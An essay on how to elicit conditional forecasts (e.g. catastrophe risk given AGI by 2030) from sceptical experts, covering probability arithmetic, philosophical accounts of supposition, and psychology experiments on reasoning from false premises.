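# Eliciting Conditional Judgments from Experts Who Reject the Premise

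## Conditional questions and the ways experts refuse them

A conditional question asks how likely one thing is if another is true. Many disputes about artificial intelligence (AI) depend on such questions. For example, if AI systems surpass people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, what happens to economic growth, jobs, or the risk of a catastrophe? In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed economists on the economic part of that question. Anyone who asks it in conversation soon meets an expert who replies that AI systems will not be that capable by 2030.

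The reply may well be right, but it doesn't answer the question. An expert can be nearly certain that AI will not surpass people by 2030 and still have a view about what would happen if it did.

### The arithmetic of "if"

The "if" part of the question is the condition, or premise, A. The outcome, B, is the event whose probability the questioner wants. A conditional forecast gives P(B|A), "the probability of B given A", which is the probability of B in the cases where A holds. An unconditional forecast gives P(B), which takes into account every way the future might go, including those in which A never happens.

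People easily confuse P(B|A) with P(A and B), the probability that both things happen. One multiplication connects them:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B|A)

The joint probability of A and the outcome can never exceed P(A), but the conditional probability of the outcome given A can. An expert who gives A a 1% chance can consistently hold that the outcome would be 90% likely if A happened, which makes the joint probability 0.9%. So when a sceptic is asked "if AI surpasses people, how likely is a catastrophe?" and answers "under 1%", a listener cannot tell whether the sceptic expects mild consequences if AI surpasses people or has lowered the answer because they doubt that it will.

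The unconditional forecast adds up the two routes to B, one through A and one without it. This is the law of total probability:

P(B) = P(A)P(B|A) + P(not A)P(B|not A)

Suppose two experts both see no risk of AI catastrophe unless AI surpasses people, so the last term is zero. An optimist thinks such AI is 90% likely and puts the chance of catastrophe at 2% if it comes. A doubter thinks it is only 5% likely but puts the chance of catastrophe at 30% if it comes. The optimist's overall risk estimate is 0.90 × 0.02, or 1.8%, and the doubter's is 0.05 × 0.30, or 1.5%. Judged by these estimates alone, the two would seem to agree, though their probabilities differ by a factor of 18 for the condition and 15 for catastrophe given the condition.

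The apparent agreement is also fragile. Once both accept that A has come true, the optimist's estimate of catastrophe rises from 1.8% to 2% and the doubter's from 1.5% to 30%. Their order can also reverse if they allow for a small risk of catastrophe without A. If each puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% when A does not happen, the optimist's total becomes 1.9% and the doubter's 2.45%.

A decision-maker needs the two parts separately because different measures bear on each. Early warning that A is approaching would be very useful to someone with the doubter's numbers, because it would greatly change their overall estimate, but of little use to someone with the optimist's. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) complain that an official can learn little from a bare 20% about whether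 any course of action would change it. They want forecasters to build their work around conditional questions. They point out that defence planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely one is.

Splitting a forecast into parts can also correct it. Molly (2025), in *Conditional Forecasting as Model Parameterization*, describes an expert who starts at about 10% for some final outcome. The expert then estimates how likely a related event is, and how likely the outcome would be with and without it. By the law of total probability, those estimates imply a 13% chance of the outcome. (This would happen, for example, if the event had a 20% chance and the outcome were 45% likely with it and 5% likely without it.) Molly does not treat the mismatch as a blunder, since an event that changes the expert's mind is worth considering.

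Few experts volunteer numbers in this form. Expert elicitation is a structured procedure that uses interviews, questionnaires or group exercises to turn experts' knowledge into probabilities or quantities. It takes work because, as Molly remarks, almost nobody finds it easy to express beliefs as probabilities.

Many studies also recruit superforecasters, generalists with a record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments. The term comes from research on geopolitical forecasting, according to Karger and colleagues. Superforecasters earned their record mostly on questions that resolve soon, so it is weaker evidence of their accuracy about the year 2100, or about a world with machines unlike any that exist.

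### Four kinds of premise rejection

Premise rejection means declining to reason from the condition. Experts may do this openly, by refusing or disputing the condition, or without saying so. In the AI debate, it takes four forms. Some experts think the condition is too improbable to be worth considering, some think it has no definite meaning, and some think asking about it does harm. Others accept the wording but imagine something much weaker than it describes.

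The most familiar reason experts give for refusing a conditional question is that its premise is improbable. Business Today's *Don't be taken by the hype* (2025) reports that Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist and Nobel laureate, doubts that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of tasks, will soon overhaul cognitive work. His forecasts are consistent with that doubt. Lichtenberg (2026) gives them as a gain of about 0.55% in total factor productivity over ten years, about 5% of tasks profitably automated in the near term, and GDP higher by 1% or 1.5%.

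These forecasts are for the AI that Acemoglu expects, not for AI that surpasses people. In comments carried by MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange with a news page, he said that for huge productivity gains from automation, "we really, really need something close to AGI". In the notation above, that is a claim about P(B|not A), because it says that huge gains won't come without AGI. It leaves P(B|A) open, and the 0.55% figure is not his estimate of what AGI would do.

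Argument can in principle overcome this refusal, because the refusal rests on a low P(A), and evidence about AI progress bears on P(A). It is less clear how much argument would help in practice. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) traces the disagreement between sceptics and "transformationalists" to questions that a new test result does not settle, such as whether non-biological intelligence is possible and how technology develops over the long run.

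An expert can reason from a condition without believing it. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed four groups of AI researchers and theorists in 2012 and 2013, and asked them to "assume for the purpose of this question" that "high-level machine intelligence" would at some point exist, meaning a machine that could do the work of most professions at least as well as a "typical human". Of 170 respondents, 28 had said that the probability of such a machine would never reach 90%, and seven that it would never reach 50%. These respondents received the same conditional questions as everyone else.

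An expert who finds the condition undefined is in a different position, since nobody can estimate what follows from a sentence without a meaning. AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone*, an essay of 2025 from the newsletter of the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, sorts definitions of AGI into three groups and finds each wanting:

- Definitions by impact, such as outperforming humans at most economically valuable work, describe the state of the world and not the machine. No laboratory test could show that a system meets them.
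- Definitions by inner workings, such as real understanding, run into the difficulty of observing those workings.
- Definitions by test performance encourage developers to beat the test, whether or not the system is useful outside it.

Another problem with using definitions by impact in conditional questions is that they build part of the outcome into the condition. For example, if someone asks what happens to jobs if AI outperforms people at most paid work, the condition already contains part of the answer. Molly rules out any such overlap.

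The term "AGI" has become more ambiguous as AI has improved. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, observed in 2026 that some serious people were already saying AGI had been achieved, while others thought it was a decade or more away. Today's best systems meet some definitions but fall well short of others. A forecaster who hears "if we reach AGI" may therefore imagine something remote or something that has already happened.

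The linguist Emily Bender goes further and rejects the vocabulary itself. In Gulan's *‘Artificial Intelligence’ Isn’t a Tool* (2026), an interviewer asked whether the benefits of AI innovation would spread across the world or stay with rich countries. "I reject the premise of this question," Bender replied, partly on the grounds that "AI innovation" does not refer to anything. Bender then said that the people growing wealthy by selling products as "AI" are concentrated in already rich countries, while people in poorer countries are exploited for data work and suffer from the mining that supplies the hardware. Bender thus gave a substantive view about distribution, but only after replacing the question's terms.

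A better question often helps with an objection of this sort, while more argument about AI's prospects does not. Müller and Bostrom coined their own term because "human-level intelligence" provoked resistance. One expert still wrote back unable to say what a "typical human" was, though they eventually persuaded that expert to answer. They later conceded that they should have said what they meant by "most" professions.

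Toner advises naming the specific milestone that is supposed to matter, such as fully automated AI research or AI that no longer needs people to supply its energy and chips. But Sarma and colleagues judge that shifting definitions explain only some of the disagreement over AGI, and that a good deal remains among people who share both the definition and the data.

Other experts understand the question but object to anyone asking it. In *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Bender (2023) contrasted "real harms" that regulators should investigate with "glorified press releases about existential risks". Horgan, in *An AI Critic Talks to a Tech School*, reports that Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna have since argued that scenarios of AI doom are an especially clever type of hype. When Senator Bernie Sanders hosted a panel on existential threats from AI,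 Bender and Hanna (2026) described it as part of his "descent into doomerism" in *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*, an episode of their podcast.

On this view, a conditional question does harm before anyone answers it, because asking it treats the condition as worth official attention. If anything can answer this objection, it is a defence of asking the question, such as the argument that a sceptic's estimate could help deflate the hype, or that a survey can cover present harms alongside remote ones. A sharper definition or news of a more capable model would not address it. Whether such questions actually draw attention away from present harms is an empirical question, and evidence could move either side.

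An expert may also refuse on more than one ground. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a longtime critic of AI, refused Müller and Bostrom's questionnaire because discussion of imminent superintelligence showed "no understanding of the failure of all work in AI", which is a judgment that the premise is improbable. He added that merely formulating such a questionnaire was biased and a waste of time, which is an objection to asking the question at all. Müller and Bostrom had foreseen such reactions and urged people to respond "even (or especially)" if they thought the exercise misguided. About 31% of those invited responded. They then pressed 28 randomly chosen non-respondents by personal email and obtained three more answers, far too few to show what the rest believed. An open refusal like Dreyfus's at least records some of the expert's reasons, although the expert's estimate is still missing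 from any average of the answers.

The last kind of refusal is silent substitution, in which the respondent answers under a more believable condition than the one stated, without saying so. The result looks like any other forecast. *Post-AGI economics as if nothing ever happens*, an essay from early 2026, argues that economists do this when they write about a world after AGI but assume that its basic structure stays as it is now. For example, standard models treat people as the only consumers, although AI systems that owned capital and had their own goals would also spend. One commenter replied that the essay lacked clear cases in which a model's conclusions fail once such assumptions are dropped.

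In reply to Steven Byrnes's *Four ways learning econ makes people dumber re future AI* (2025), a professor of economics wrote that colleagues typically think, "by an unspoken assumption", that all AI will remain a tool in people's hands. Another reader said the same economists simply doubt that superintelligence will arrive within a decade or so. Byrnes objected that people plan for the climate of 2050 and 2100 without difficulty, and that anyone who truly expected superintelligence within fifty years would treat it as central. Both explanations fit a mild economic forecast equally well, and neither comes from the economists in question, who did not say what they were picturing.

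An expert who predicts mild consequences can still be answering the conditional question. AI Snake Oil grants for the sake of argument that general-purpose systems reach some agreed threshold, and still expects the economic effects to take decades, because firms must develop products, retrain staff and reorganise, as they did with electricity and computing. It also argues that people can keep highly capable AI as a tool. An opponent may think both claims are wrong, but can dispute them directly because they are about what follows from the condition.

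Numbers alone seldom distinguish the two cases. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger describes a project with 11 people sceptical of AI risk and 11 concerned about it. The organisers defined "powerful AI" as systems that exceed human cognitive performance in at least 95% of economically relevant domains. The sceptics gave such systems a 90% chance of arriving by 2100, and the concerned group gave them 88%. Yet the median sceptic had put the chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.1%, and the median concerned participant had put it at 25%. Doubt about the stated condition explains none of that gap. If such a catastrophe would require powerful AI, dividing each group's catastrophe estimate by its estimate for powerful AI gives a rough P(B|A) of 0.11% for the sceptics and 28% for the concerned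 group.

Karger suggests that the groups may have differed over how large an advance the definition implied. Another explanation is that the sceptics sincerely expected trouble to come slowly, as their long-term forecasts suggest. They gave a wider set of AI disasters a 30% chance over the next thousand years, compared with 40% from the concerned group. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the two sides hardly converged, so more debate of the same sort was unlikely to show which explanation is right.

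Experts may picture different things even when a condition is carefully drafted, as the 95% definition was. Toner quotes the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra's warning that "bloodless phrases" such as "cognitive tasks" and "virtually all" let people imagine massively different things. This is a reason to use conditions that a reader can visualise, such as a civilisation whose energy output grows tenfold every year. A respondent who imagines a better office assistant instead will find the substitution much harder to overlook.

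## Learning, stipulating and intervening: three meanings of "suppose"

Two people who picture the same AI system can still disagree about what would follow from its arrival, because the word "suppose" leaves open what else they should assume is different. A sceptic has reasons for thinking that AGI won't arrive by 2030. When someone asks her to suppose that it does, she can give up those reasons, or she can keep them and treat AGI as a freak exception. Both are ways of answering the question, but they may lead to very different probabilities.

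Gebharter, Feldbacher-Escamilla and Sikorski (2026) show the difference with an office fire alarm in *A causal theory of suppositional reasoning*. In their example, the chance of a fire is 0.5%, and the alarm sounds in 98% of cases with a fire and 15% of cases without one. Someone who learns that the alarm is sounding should raise the probability of a fire to 3.2%. Someone who supposes that a malfunction set it off should leave that probability at 0.5%. The chance of an evacuation is 98% either way, because it depends on the alarm, not on what triggered it.

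A catastrophe from AGI would probably depend on both things: on AGI itself, and on whatever made AGI possible.

### One sceptic, three answers

Take an invented sceptic who gives AGI by 2030 a 2% chance. Her main uncertainty is about the technical barriers to building it, which she thinks are probably strong. She also distinguishes AI that only just meets the definition of AGI from AI that goes far past it. Her beliefs can be laid out as 1,000 equally likely futures:

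| Barriers | All futures | AGI just meets the definition | AGI goes far past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 100 | 4 | 12 |
| Strong | 900 | 3 | 1 |

AGI arrives in 20 of the 1,000. She puts the chance of a catastrophe at 4% if AGI barely meets the definition and 44% if it far exceeds it.

Suppose first that she learns that AGI has arrived. The rule for learning is Bayesian conditioning: discard every future without AGI and keep the relative weights of the rest. Of the 20 that remain, 16 have weak barriers, so her probability for weak barriers jumps from 10% to 80%. The news has shown her that progress was faster than she thought. AGI goes far past the definition in 13 of the 20, and her risk of catastrophe is

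(7 × 4% + 13 × 44%) / 20 = 30%

This is P(B|A) as probability theory defines it. Molly asks for the same quantity when the expert has to say what they would think about the outcome "if I knew" the condition was true. The statistician Bruno de Finetti compared this kind of conditional to a bet that is called off if the condition fails, which is also how conditional prediction markets work.

To stipulate the condition, she changes her beliefs as little as possible while treating it as true. The idea is usually traced to a 1929 remark by the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Logic of Conditionals*. Ramsey wrote that two people arguing over "if p, then q" are "adding p hypothetically to their stock of knowledge" and arguing about q on that basis. Philosophers call this the Ramsey test. Ernest Adams interpreted it as conditional probability,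 which gives the same answer as learning. Robert Stalnaker interpreted it using possible worlds, so that "if A, then B" is true when B holds in the nearest world to ours in which A holds.

David Lewis worked out the probabilities that go with Stalnaker's account. His rule, imaging, moves the probability of each world without A to the nearest world with A. For the sceptic, 980 futures have no AGI. If "nearest" means most alike in what AI can do, then the nearest AGI future to each of them has the same barriers and an AI that only just meets the definition. All 980 therefore join the seven that were already there, and her risk becomes

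(987 × 4% + 13 × 44%) / 1,000 = 4.5%

An example from the philosopher Dorothy Edgington, also in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, shows the same effect without involving AI. Of 100 straws, 90 are 10 cm long, one is 11 cm and nine are 20 cm. If a randomly drawn straw is longer than 10 cm, how likely is it to be shorter than 15 cm? Conditioning gives 10%, because only one of the ten longer straws qualifies. Imaging gives 91%, because it moves the probability of each 10 cm straw to the 11 cm one.

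Lewis pointed out that imaging and conditioning each make a minimal change in their own way, although imaging can seem the more cautious rule. Eva, Shear and Fitelson (2022) quote his explanation in *Four Approaches to Supposition*: imaging never moves probability from one world to a less similar world than it has to, and conditioning leaves the relative probabilities of the A-worlds unchanged. An instruction to "change as little as possible" therefore leaves the respondent to decide what counts as a small change.

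A sceptic who says 4.5% here has accepted the condition. AI meets the definition in every future she considers, but only by the smallest available margin. She would have said 30% if asked what she would think on hearing the news. A questioner who wanted that answer could easily mistake her for someone who never accepted the premise.

Intervening means bringing about the condition, A, from outside. The standard tool is the do-operator of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which works on a causal model, a set of equations stating how each variable depends on its causes. In *Physical and Metaphysical Counterfactuals* (2017), Pearl describes the operation as a "mini-surgery" that deletes the equation that normally determines A, sets A to true and leaves the other equations alone. He notes that without this step, people would tamper with barometers to make storms less likely, although a barometer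 reading is only evidence about the weather and has no effect on it.

If AGI is imposed on the sceptic's world in this way, the barriers stay as she believes them to be, weak with a probability of 10% and strong with a probability of 90%. From the table, her risk given AGI is 34% when barriers are weak and 14% when they are strong. So the answer is

0.10 × 34% + 0.90 × 14% = 16%

Pearl proved that the do-operator gives the same result as imaging if all worlds with the same past count as equally near, and if the probability moved to them is divided in proportion to how likely they already were. The sceptic's two figures differ because her version of imaging breaks the first condition by treating the narrowest crossing of the threshold as nearer than the others.

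Learning doesn't always produce the highest risk estimate. If weak barriers meant that AGI was easy to understand and control, the two risks might be reversed, at 14% with weak barriers and 34% with strong ones. Learning would then give an estimate of 18%, and intervening would give 32%.

The questioner should choose between these answers based on the decision at hand. A government preparing for AGI needs the learning answer, because if AGI comes, it will be in the kind of world that produces it. A government deciding whether to give a finished system to an ally needs the intervening answer, because the gift would change what the ally has without changing how hard AGI is to build.

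### Why grammar does not settle the matter

English has two forms of conditional that seem to match this distinction. Most people accept the indicative conditional "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did", because Kennedy was certainly shot. Many reject the counterfactual conditional "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have". The indicative is evidential and is about what to conclude on learning that Oswald was innocent, while the counterfactual is causal and is about how events would have gone if he had not fired or had missed.

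However, grammar and meaning match only loosely. Gebharter and colleagues mention the remark that the King would have been in the castle if the flag had been up. It is counterfactual in form, although the flag is only evidence of where the King is. Conditionals about the future are harder still to classify. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indicative Conditionals* (2001) gives an example in which a speaker warns "If you go in you will get hurt", the roof collapses, and the speaker then says that the listener would have been hurt if they had gone in. The speaker has switched from an indicative to a counterfactual without changing their opinion, and philosophers still disagree about which group such "will" sentences belong to.

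Most forecasting questions about AI are "will" sentences, which don't make clear which reading of "suppose" is meant. Müller and Bostrom told respondents to "assume for the purpose of this question" that a machine exists, but that wording doesn't make it clear either.

### Can someone who says "impossible" answer?

A low probability is no obstacle. The sceptic above had no difficulty at 2%, and the arithmetic would work equally well at 0.002%.

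At exactly zero, the learning answer runs into a problem. The usual definition is a ratio:

P(B|A) = P(A and B) / P(A)

If P(A) is zero, so is P(A and B), and the formula gives zero divided by zero. The philosopher Alan Hájek calls the ratio analysis "mute" in such cases, although the conditional probability may be clear. If someone picks a point at random from the Earth's surface, the chance that it lies exactly on the equator is zero. Yet if it does lie there, the chance that it is in the western hemisphere is surely one half.

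Makinson (2011), in *Conditional Probability in the Light of Qualitative Belief Change*, uses the term "critical zone" for conditions that are consistent but have zero probability. Rudolf Carnap eliminated this zone by allowing only contradictions to have zero probability. Under that rule, an expert who calls AGI impossible must mean either that the idea contradicts itself or that its probability is tiny. Makinson reports the objection that the rule erases the difference between what logic excludes and what is merely as improbable as anything can be.

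Karl Popper and Alfréd Rényi instead made conditional probability the basic notion. In their systems, P(B|A) is a function of two statements that obeys its own axioms, rather than a ratio of two other numbers, and the ordinary P(B) is the special case in which the condition is trivially true. Rényi restricted the function to a chosen set of admissible conditions. Popper allowed any condition, and as Easwaran explains in *Conditional Probabilities*, this divides conditions into two kinds. Given a "normal" condition, probabilities behave as usual, even if the condition has zero probability. Given an "abnormal" condition, such as any contradiction, every statement has a probability of 1, including the denial of the condition.

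So an expert who says "impossible" can coherently answer, provided they don't mean that the condition contradicts itself, but their other beliefs don't determine the answer. Pruss (2015), in *Mixing and matching conditional probabilities*, points out that taking the probabilities given zero-probability conditions from one Popper function and all the rest from another still gives a Popper function. An expert who gives AGI no chance could say that catastrophe is 1% likely if AGI comes, or 90%, without contradicting any unconditional forecast. The questioner therefore has to ask for the number directly and cannot check it against the expert's unconditional forecasts.

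Some philosophers doubt that people have conditional probabilities given a premise they have ruled out. Easwaran argues that once everyone knows a coin has landed heads, the probability of anything given tails no longer has a clear meaning, because nobody can learn what they have completely ruled out. Hájek holds that the probability of tails given tails is still 1. Easwaran accepts that people can first give up a belief and then take in new information, but regards this as a separate process that starts from a different state of mind.

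That separate process is the useful one for elicitation. An expert might be certain that AGI requires a robot body and that nobody will build a suitable body by 2030. If AGI arrived by then anyway, at least one of those beliefs would be false. Dropping the first leaves a world of disembodied software that anyone can copy, while dropping the second leaves a world of expensive machines. The two worlds carry different risks, and the expert's present certainty does not determine which one to imagine. An interviewer learns more by asking which belief the expert would abandon than by insisting on a number.

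Stipulating and intervening are easier for such an expert, because neither requires them to treat AGI as a live possibility. Imaging needs only a nearest world in which AGI exists, and intervening needs a causal model that covers the case. Ramsey wrote that for someone certain that p is false, the question can only be one "about what follows from certain laws or hypothesis". An economist who thinks AGI impossible can still work out what a theory of wages implies if machines do all the work.

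### When refusing is the right answer

Sometimes an expert declines because the condition does not pick out a definite situation. Pearl shows that "It depends how it happened" can then be the right answer rather than an evasive one. The do-operator applies to a specific action, such as painting a wall green, but it applies to "paint the wall green or purple" only if someone says how the colour is chosen.

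Pearl's example is a diner who has just had a terrible meal and wishes the party had asked its taxi driver for either of the town's other two restaurants. Drivers normally take 80% of customers to the first restaurant, the bad one, and 10% to each of the others. These overall figures are compatible with the party being equally likely to end up at either alternative. They are also compatible with a tenth of the drivers taking everyone to the third restaurant while the rest choose between the first and second, in which case ruling out the first would send 90% of customers to the second. The strict reply to the diner is therefore a range, from the quality of one alternative to the quality of the other.

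"AGI by 2030" also combines two possibilities, AI that just meets the definition and AI that far exceeds it. The sceptic's figure of 16% depends on the assumption that, for each kind of barrier, an imposed AGI would fall into these two categories in the proportions she already expected. Without that assumption, her answer could be anywhere from 4% to 44%. The condition also doesn't specify who controls the system or how many copies exist. An expert who refuses to give a single number accurately reflects how much the question leaves open.

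The usual fix is to say how the condition came about. An expert can reason about a condition such as "In 2030 one company builds a system that just meets the definition, and no rival can copy it for two years." Huber's *Intervening is Imaging is Conditioning* gives theoretical support for this approach. It distinguishes the information that A is true from the information that A has been made true, and proves that, in a standard class of causal models, the intervening answer equals the conditional probability given that A has been made true. Question writers can therefore put much of the difference between readings into the condition itself.

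Each added detail narrows the case, so an expert's 4% for that one company no longer answers the question about AGI in general. To answer the general question, someone must ask about several routes to AGI and weight the answers using the law of total probability. Adding detail also fails when the condition contradicts itself, and it does little for a respondent who, like Bender, finds no definite meaning in the term "AGI".

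An expert has much less reason to answer "it depends" when the question is about learning. She can weight the possible routes to AGI by her own beliefs and average over them, so nobody needs to specify one. The sceptic, for example, thinks that AGI, if it comes, will go far past the definition in 13 cases out of 20. An expert can't average this way only if she gives every route zero probability.

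### Wordings that select a reading

Because grammar won't do the work, a question has to state what the respondent may revise and what must stay fixed. These versions ask the sceptic for different numbers:

- Learning: "Suppose you learn from a source you trust that AGI arrived in 2030, but not how. Change any belief that this news would lead you to change. How likely do you now think a catastrophe is by 2050?"
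- Stipulating: "Take the future you actually expect and alter it just enough for AGI to arrive by 2030. What did you alter? In that future, how likely is a catastrophe by 2050?"
- Intervening: "Suppose that in 2030 an outsider gives one company a finished AGI that just meets the definition. Everything you believe about how hard AGI is to build remains true. How likely is a catastrophe by 2050?"

If an expert has called the condition impossible, the interviewer needs to ask another question before the learning version: "If AGI did arrive in 2030, which of your current beliefs would you give up first?"

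## Why people resist premises they think are false

Careful wording can make clear what a respondent should revise and what to leave alone, but it can't ensure that the respondent does so. Even when a question clearly says "suppose that", people often keep reasoning from the world they know. Psychologists have been recording this habit since the 1930s.

An expert's doubt about a premise often needs no psychological explanation. Many confident predictions about technology have failed, and an expert who gives a dramatic condition A a low probability may simply know the subject well. That judgment can become outdated when the technology moves quickly, but new evidence can correct it. If doubting A also leads the expert to lower P(B|A), however, something other than the evidence against A is influencing that estimate.

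Most participants in the relevant experiments were lay people, and many were small children. The psychologist Philip Tetlock did study professional experts' judgments about history and foreign policy. Few studies have tested AI experts directly, so any prediction about those experts is an extrapolation.

### Answering from experience

The Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria led expeditions to Uzbekistan and Kyrgyzstan in 1931 and 1932 (Khan, 2014, *On One Expedition for the Study of Cognitive Processes among the Peoples*). He wanted to know whether schooling and collective farming were changing how people thought. The five groups he compared ranged from illiterate women in remote villages to women at a teachers' school. In *The Making of Mind*, Luria describes long conversations in tea houses and around campfires, during which the interviewers gradually introduced prepared problems. Many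 were syllogisms, in which two premises force a conclusion. In one, the interviewer told villagers that every bear in the snowy far north is white and that Novaya Zemlya is there, and then asked what colour its bears were.

A 37-year-old villager replied that there were different sorts of bears and that he had only seen a black one. He added that a man of sixty or eighty who said he had seen a white bear could be believed. The interviewer kept asking what the words implied, and the villager finally answered, "What I know, I say, and nothing beyond that!" A young Uzbek who was listening easily drew the expected conclusion.

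Luria thought such villagers were capable of logic. They reasoned well about matters of direct concern to them, and some eventually agreed that, going by the interviewer's words, cotton could not grow in cold, damp England. He attributed their difficulty first to mistrust of any premise outside their own experience. They also tended to hear a general rule as a remark about one particular case. He reports that the educated groups drew the right conclusions immediately, whether or not the premises were true, but he gives no percentages for any group.

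Other readings of the interviews are possible. Language Log's *One question, two answers, three interpretations* reproduces an exchange in which an interviewer told a villager that there were no camels in Germany, then asked whether a particular German city had any. The villager thought a large city would have camels, because Kazakhs or Kirghiz would live there. Mark Liberman, a linguist, observes in the comments that this is a valid argument from the villager's own premise. Another commenter suggests that it is safest to stick to what one has seen when officials from far away ask what look like trick questions. This explanation is plausible for interviews held during Soviet collectivisation. The farm activists and students who did better had more schooling, but they may also have been more willing to cooperate with the visitors.

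Another possible explanation is that people mistake hypothetical problems for tests of fact. The American psychologist Sylvia Scribner suspected this of Kpelle villagers in West Africa in *Situating the experiment in cross-cultural research* (1976). Michael Cole and colleagues had already found that the villagers solved syllogisms no better than chance, while Kpelle high-school students did about as well as American students. Scribner worked with translators on instructions explaining that the task was hypothetical, added practice problems, and afterwards asked people to make up a problem of the same kind.

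A tailor offered this problem: your son is up a palm tree cutting nuts while you cook for him, and you hear a sound. How can you find out whether a nut fell or your son did? The problem calls for reasoning, but it has several good answers, none of which follows necessarily from the premises. It resembles a type of Kpelle riddle won by whoever argues most persuasively. The villagers may have cared less about saying yes or no than about finding a clever reason. Scribner concluded that her instructions had covered every essential feature of the task but had still failed to convey it.

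An AI expert with years of public debate behind them might mistake "if AI surpasses people by 2030" for the opening of an argument and try to win it by attacking the premise. Scribner describes a technique that may help. Joseph Glick asked Kpelle farmers to group objects that belonged together, and most of them grouped the objects by use, which they considered the clever way. When Glick asked one farmer to do it as a stupid person would, the farmer sorted them perfectly by category. A sceptic could likewise be asked to answer as a colleague who expects AGI would. The reply would show that the sceptic can reason from the premise, but the estimate would represent the colleague's view rather than the sceptic's own.

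According to *Reasoning Across Cultures*, a review by Burnett and Medin, Scribner's later work proposed that schooling moves people from an "empirical bias", a tendency to draw on personal experience, towards a more theoretical approach that can use hypothetical premises. Experiments with children complicate that account. In *Merds That Laugh Don't Like Mushrooms* (1984), Hawkins, Pea and colleagues read 24 short syllogisms to 40 children aged four and five in Manhattan, after asking them to pretend that everything in the stories was true. Eight problems agreed with what the children knew, eight contradicted it (for instance, glasses that bounce), and eight were about invented creatures such as purple "bangas" that sneeze at people.

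The children averaged about 7.5 correct answers out of eight when the premises agreed with their knowledge, 5.8 when the premises were about invented creatures, and 1.0 when the premises contradicted what they knew. Every question had a yes-or-no answer, so guessing would have produced about four correct answers. A score of one means the children were consistently answering from the real world. Children who heard the problems about invented creatures first did better on them, averaging 7.5, but still averaged only 1.6 on the contradictory problems.

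Make-believe can overcome even a direct contradiction. In Dias and Harris, in *Realidade X fantasia* ("Reality or Fantasy"), 64 children in Oxford heard eight problems of the form "All fish live in trees. Tot is a fish. Does Tot live in water?" The experimenter read the problems to half of the children in an ordinary voice, after suggesting that they all pretend the stories were true. With the other half, she pretended to come from another planet where everything was different, and told the same premises as a dramatic story about what she had seen there. The average numbers of correct answers, out of eight, were:

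| Age | Ordinary reading | Story from another planet |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.4 | 4.3 |
| 6 | 4.8 | 7.4 |

In two smaller experiments, Dias and Harris tested whether toys used to act out the premises had helped earlier groups only by helping them remember the premises. Hiding the toys made no significant difference. The younger children's score of 4.3 out of eight in the table is about what guessing would give. The planet story mostly stopped four-year-olds from answering against the premise, while six-year-olds who heard it got nearly all the answers right.

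Harris and colleagues, in *Logical reasoning and fantasy contexts*, report that a fantasy setting removed the difference in reasoning between five-year-olds who attended school and Brazilian five-year-olds who had never attended. In *Reasoning From Unfamiliar Premises*, Dias, Roazzi and Harris (2005) then tested two groups of adults, one illiterate and one with little schooling. With a minimal prompt, both groups showed the bias that Luria had described. When the researchers set the premises on a distant planet, both groups reasoned accurately and justified their conclusions from what they had heard.

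Inability is a poor explanation for AI experts' resistance, since they have plenty of schooling and children seem able to reason from false premises without make-believe from about the age of ten. But survey designers may need to do more than tell experts to accept a premise. The children in the ordinary-reading group were explicitly told to pretend, much as Müller and Bostrom asked respondents to "assume for the purpose of this question", and the instruction was not enough. Experts may keep to a condition better if the question sets it in an invented place, such as a country whose machines already do all the work that people do elsewhere.

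A forecast, unlike a syllogism, requires knowledge beyond its premises. The premises contain everything a child needs to decide where Tot lives, so the child succeeds by ignoring the rest of the world. An economist forecasting wages in the invented country has to ignore what she knows about the limits of today's AI but keep using what she knows about firms, laws and voters. If the setting is as strange as another planet, she may ignore both. Believable premises may cause difficulty too. *A Curious Belief-Bias Effect* proposes that people reason more easily from clearly false premises than from relatively believable ones, because they can more easily hold back real-world knowledge when the premise is plainly untrue. If this is right, AGI by 2030 is an awkward premise to choose, because many sceptics find it half-believable.

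### Repairing the premise without saying so

Luria's villagers mostly said openly that they would not go beyond what they knew. In other experiments, people appear to accept a scenario but answer as if it were a different one. Some of the clearest measurements of this silent substitution come from trolley problems in moral philosophy.

In the standard case, a runaway train will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In the footbridge version, the only way to stop the train is to push a person in front of it. Both versions present the outcomes as certain, so researchers had attributed the difference in people's choices to moral judgment. *Impact of uncertainty and ambiguous outcome phrasing on moral decision-making* (Shou, Olney and colleagues, 2020) tested whether participants believed the wording. In the first study, 84 people recruited online read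 18 such dilemmas, said which option was morally better, and estimated how likely each outcome was.

Participants put the chance that the five would survive the sacrifice at 100% in only 13.6% of their answers. Their average estimate was 84% when they could divert the train and 69% when they had to push someone. These estimates also correlated with their choices. An increase of one standard deviation in the estimated chance of saving the five roughly doubled the odds of endorsing the sacrifice, and a similar increase in the estimated chance that the five would otherwise die multiplied them by two and a half.

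The estimates could have been excuses that participants made up after choosing. Shou and colleagues tested this with four of the dilemmas by adding a third option that was plainly better, so that participants had no reason to justify either of the original two. The estimates did not change significantly. *Intuitive Probabilities and the Limitation of Moral Imagination* (Ryazanov, Knutzen and colleagues, 2018) reported a similar finding from seven studies with 968 participants. Even when participants were told explicitly that an action would have a particular result, they substituted their own sense of how likely it was, and their moral judgments followed their own estimates.

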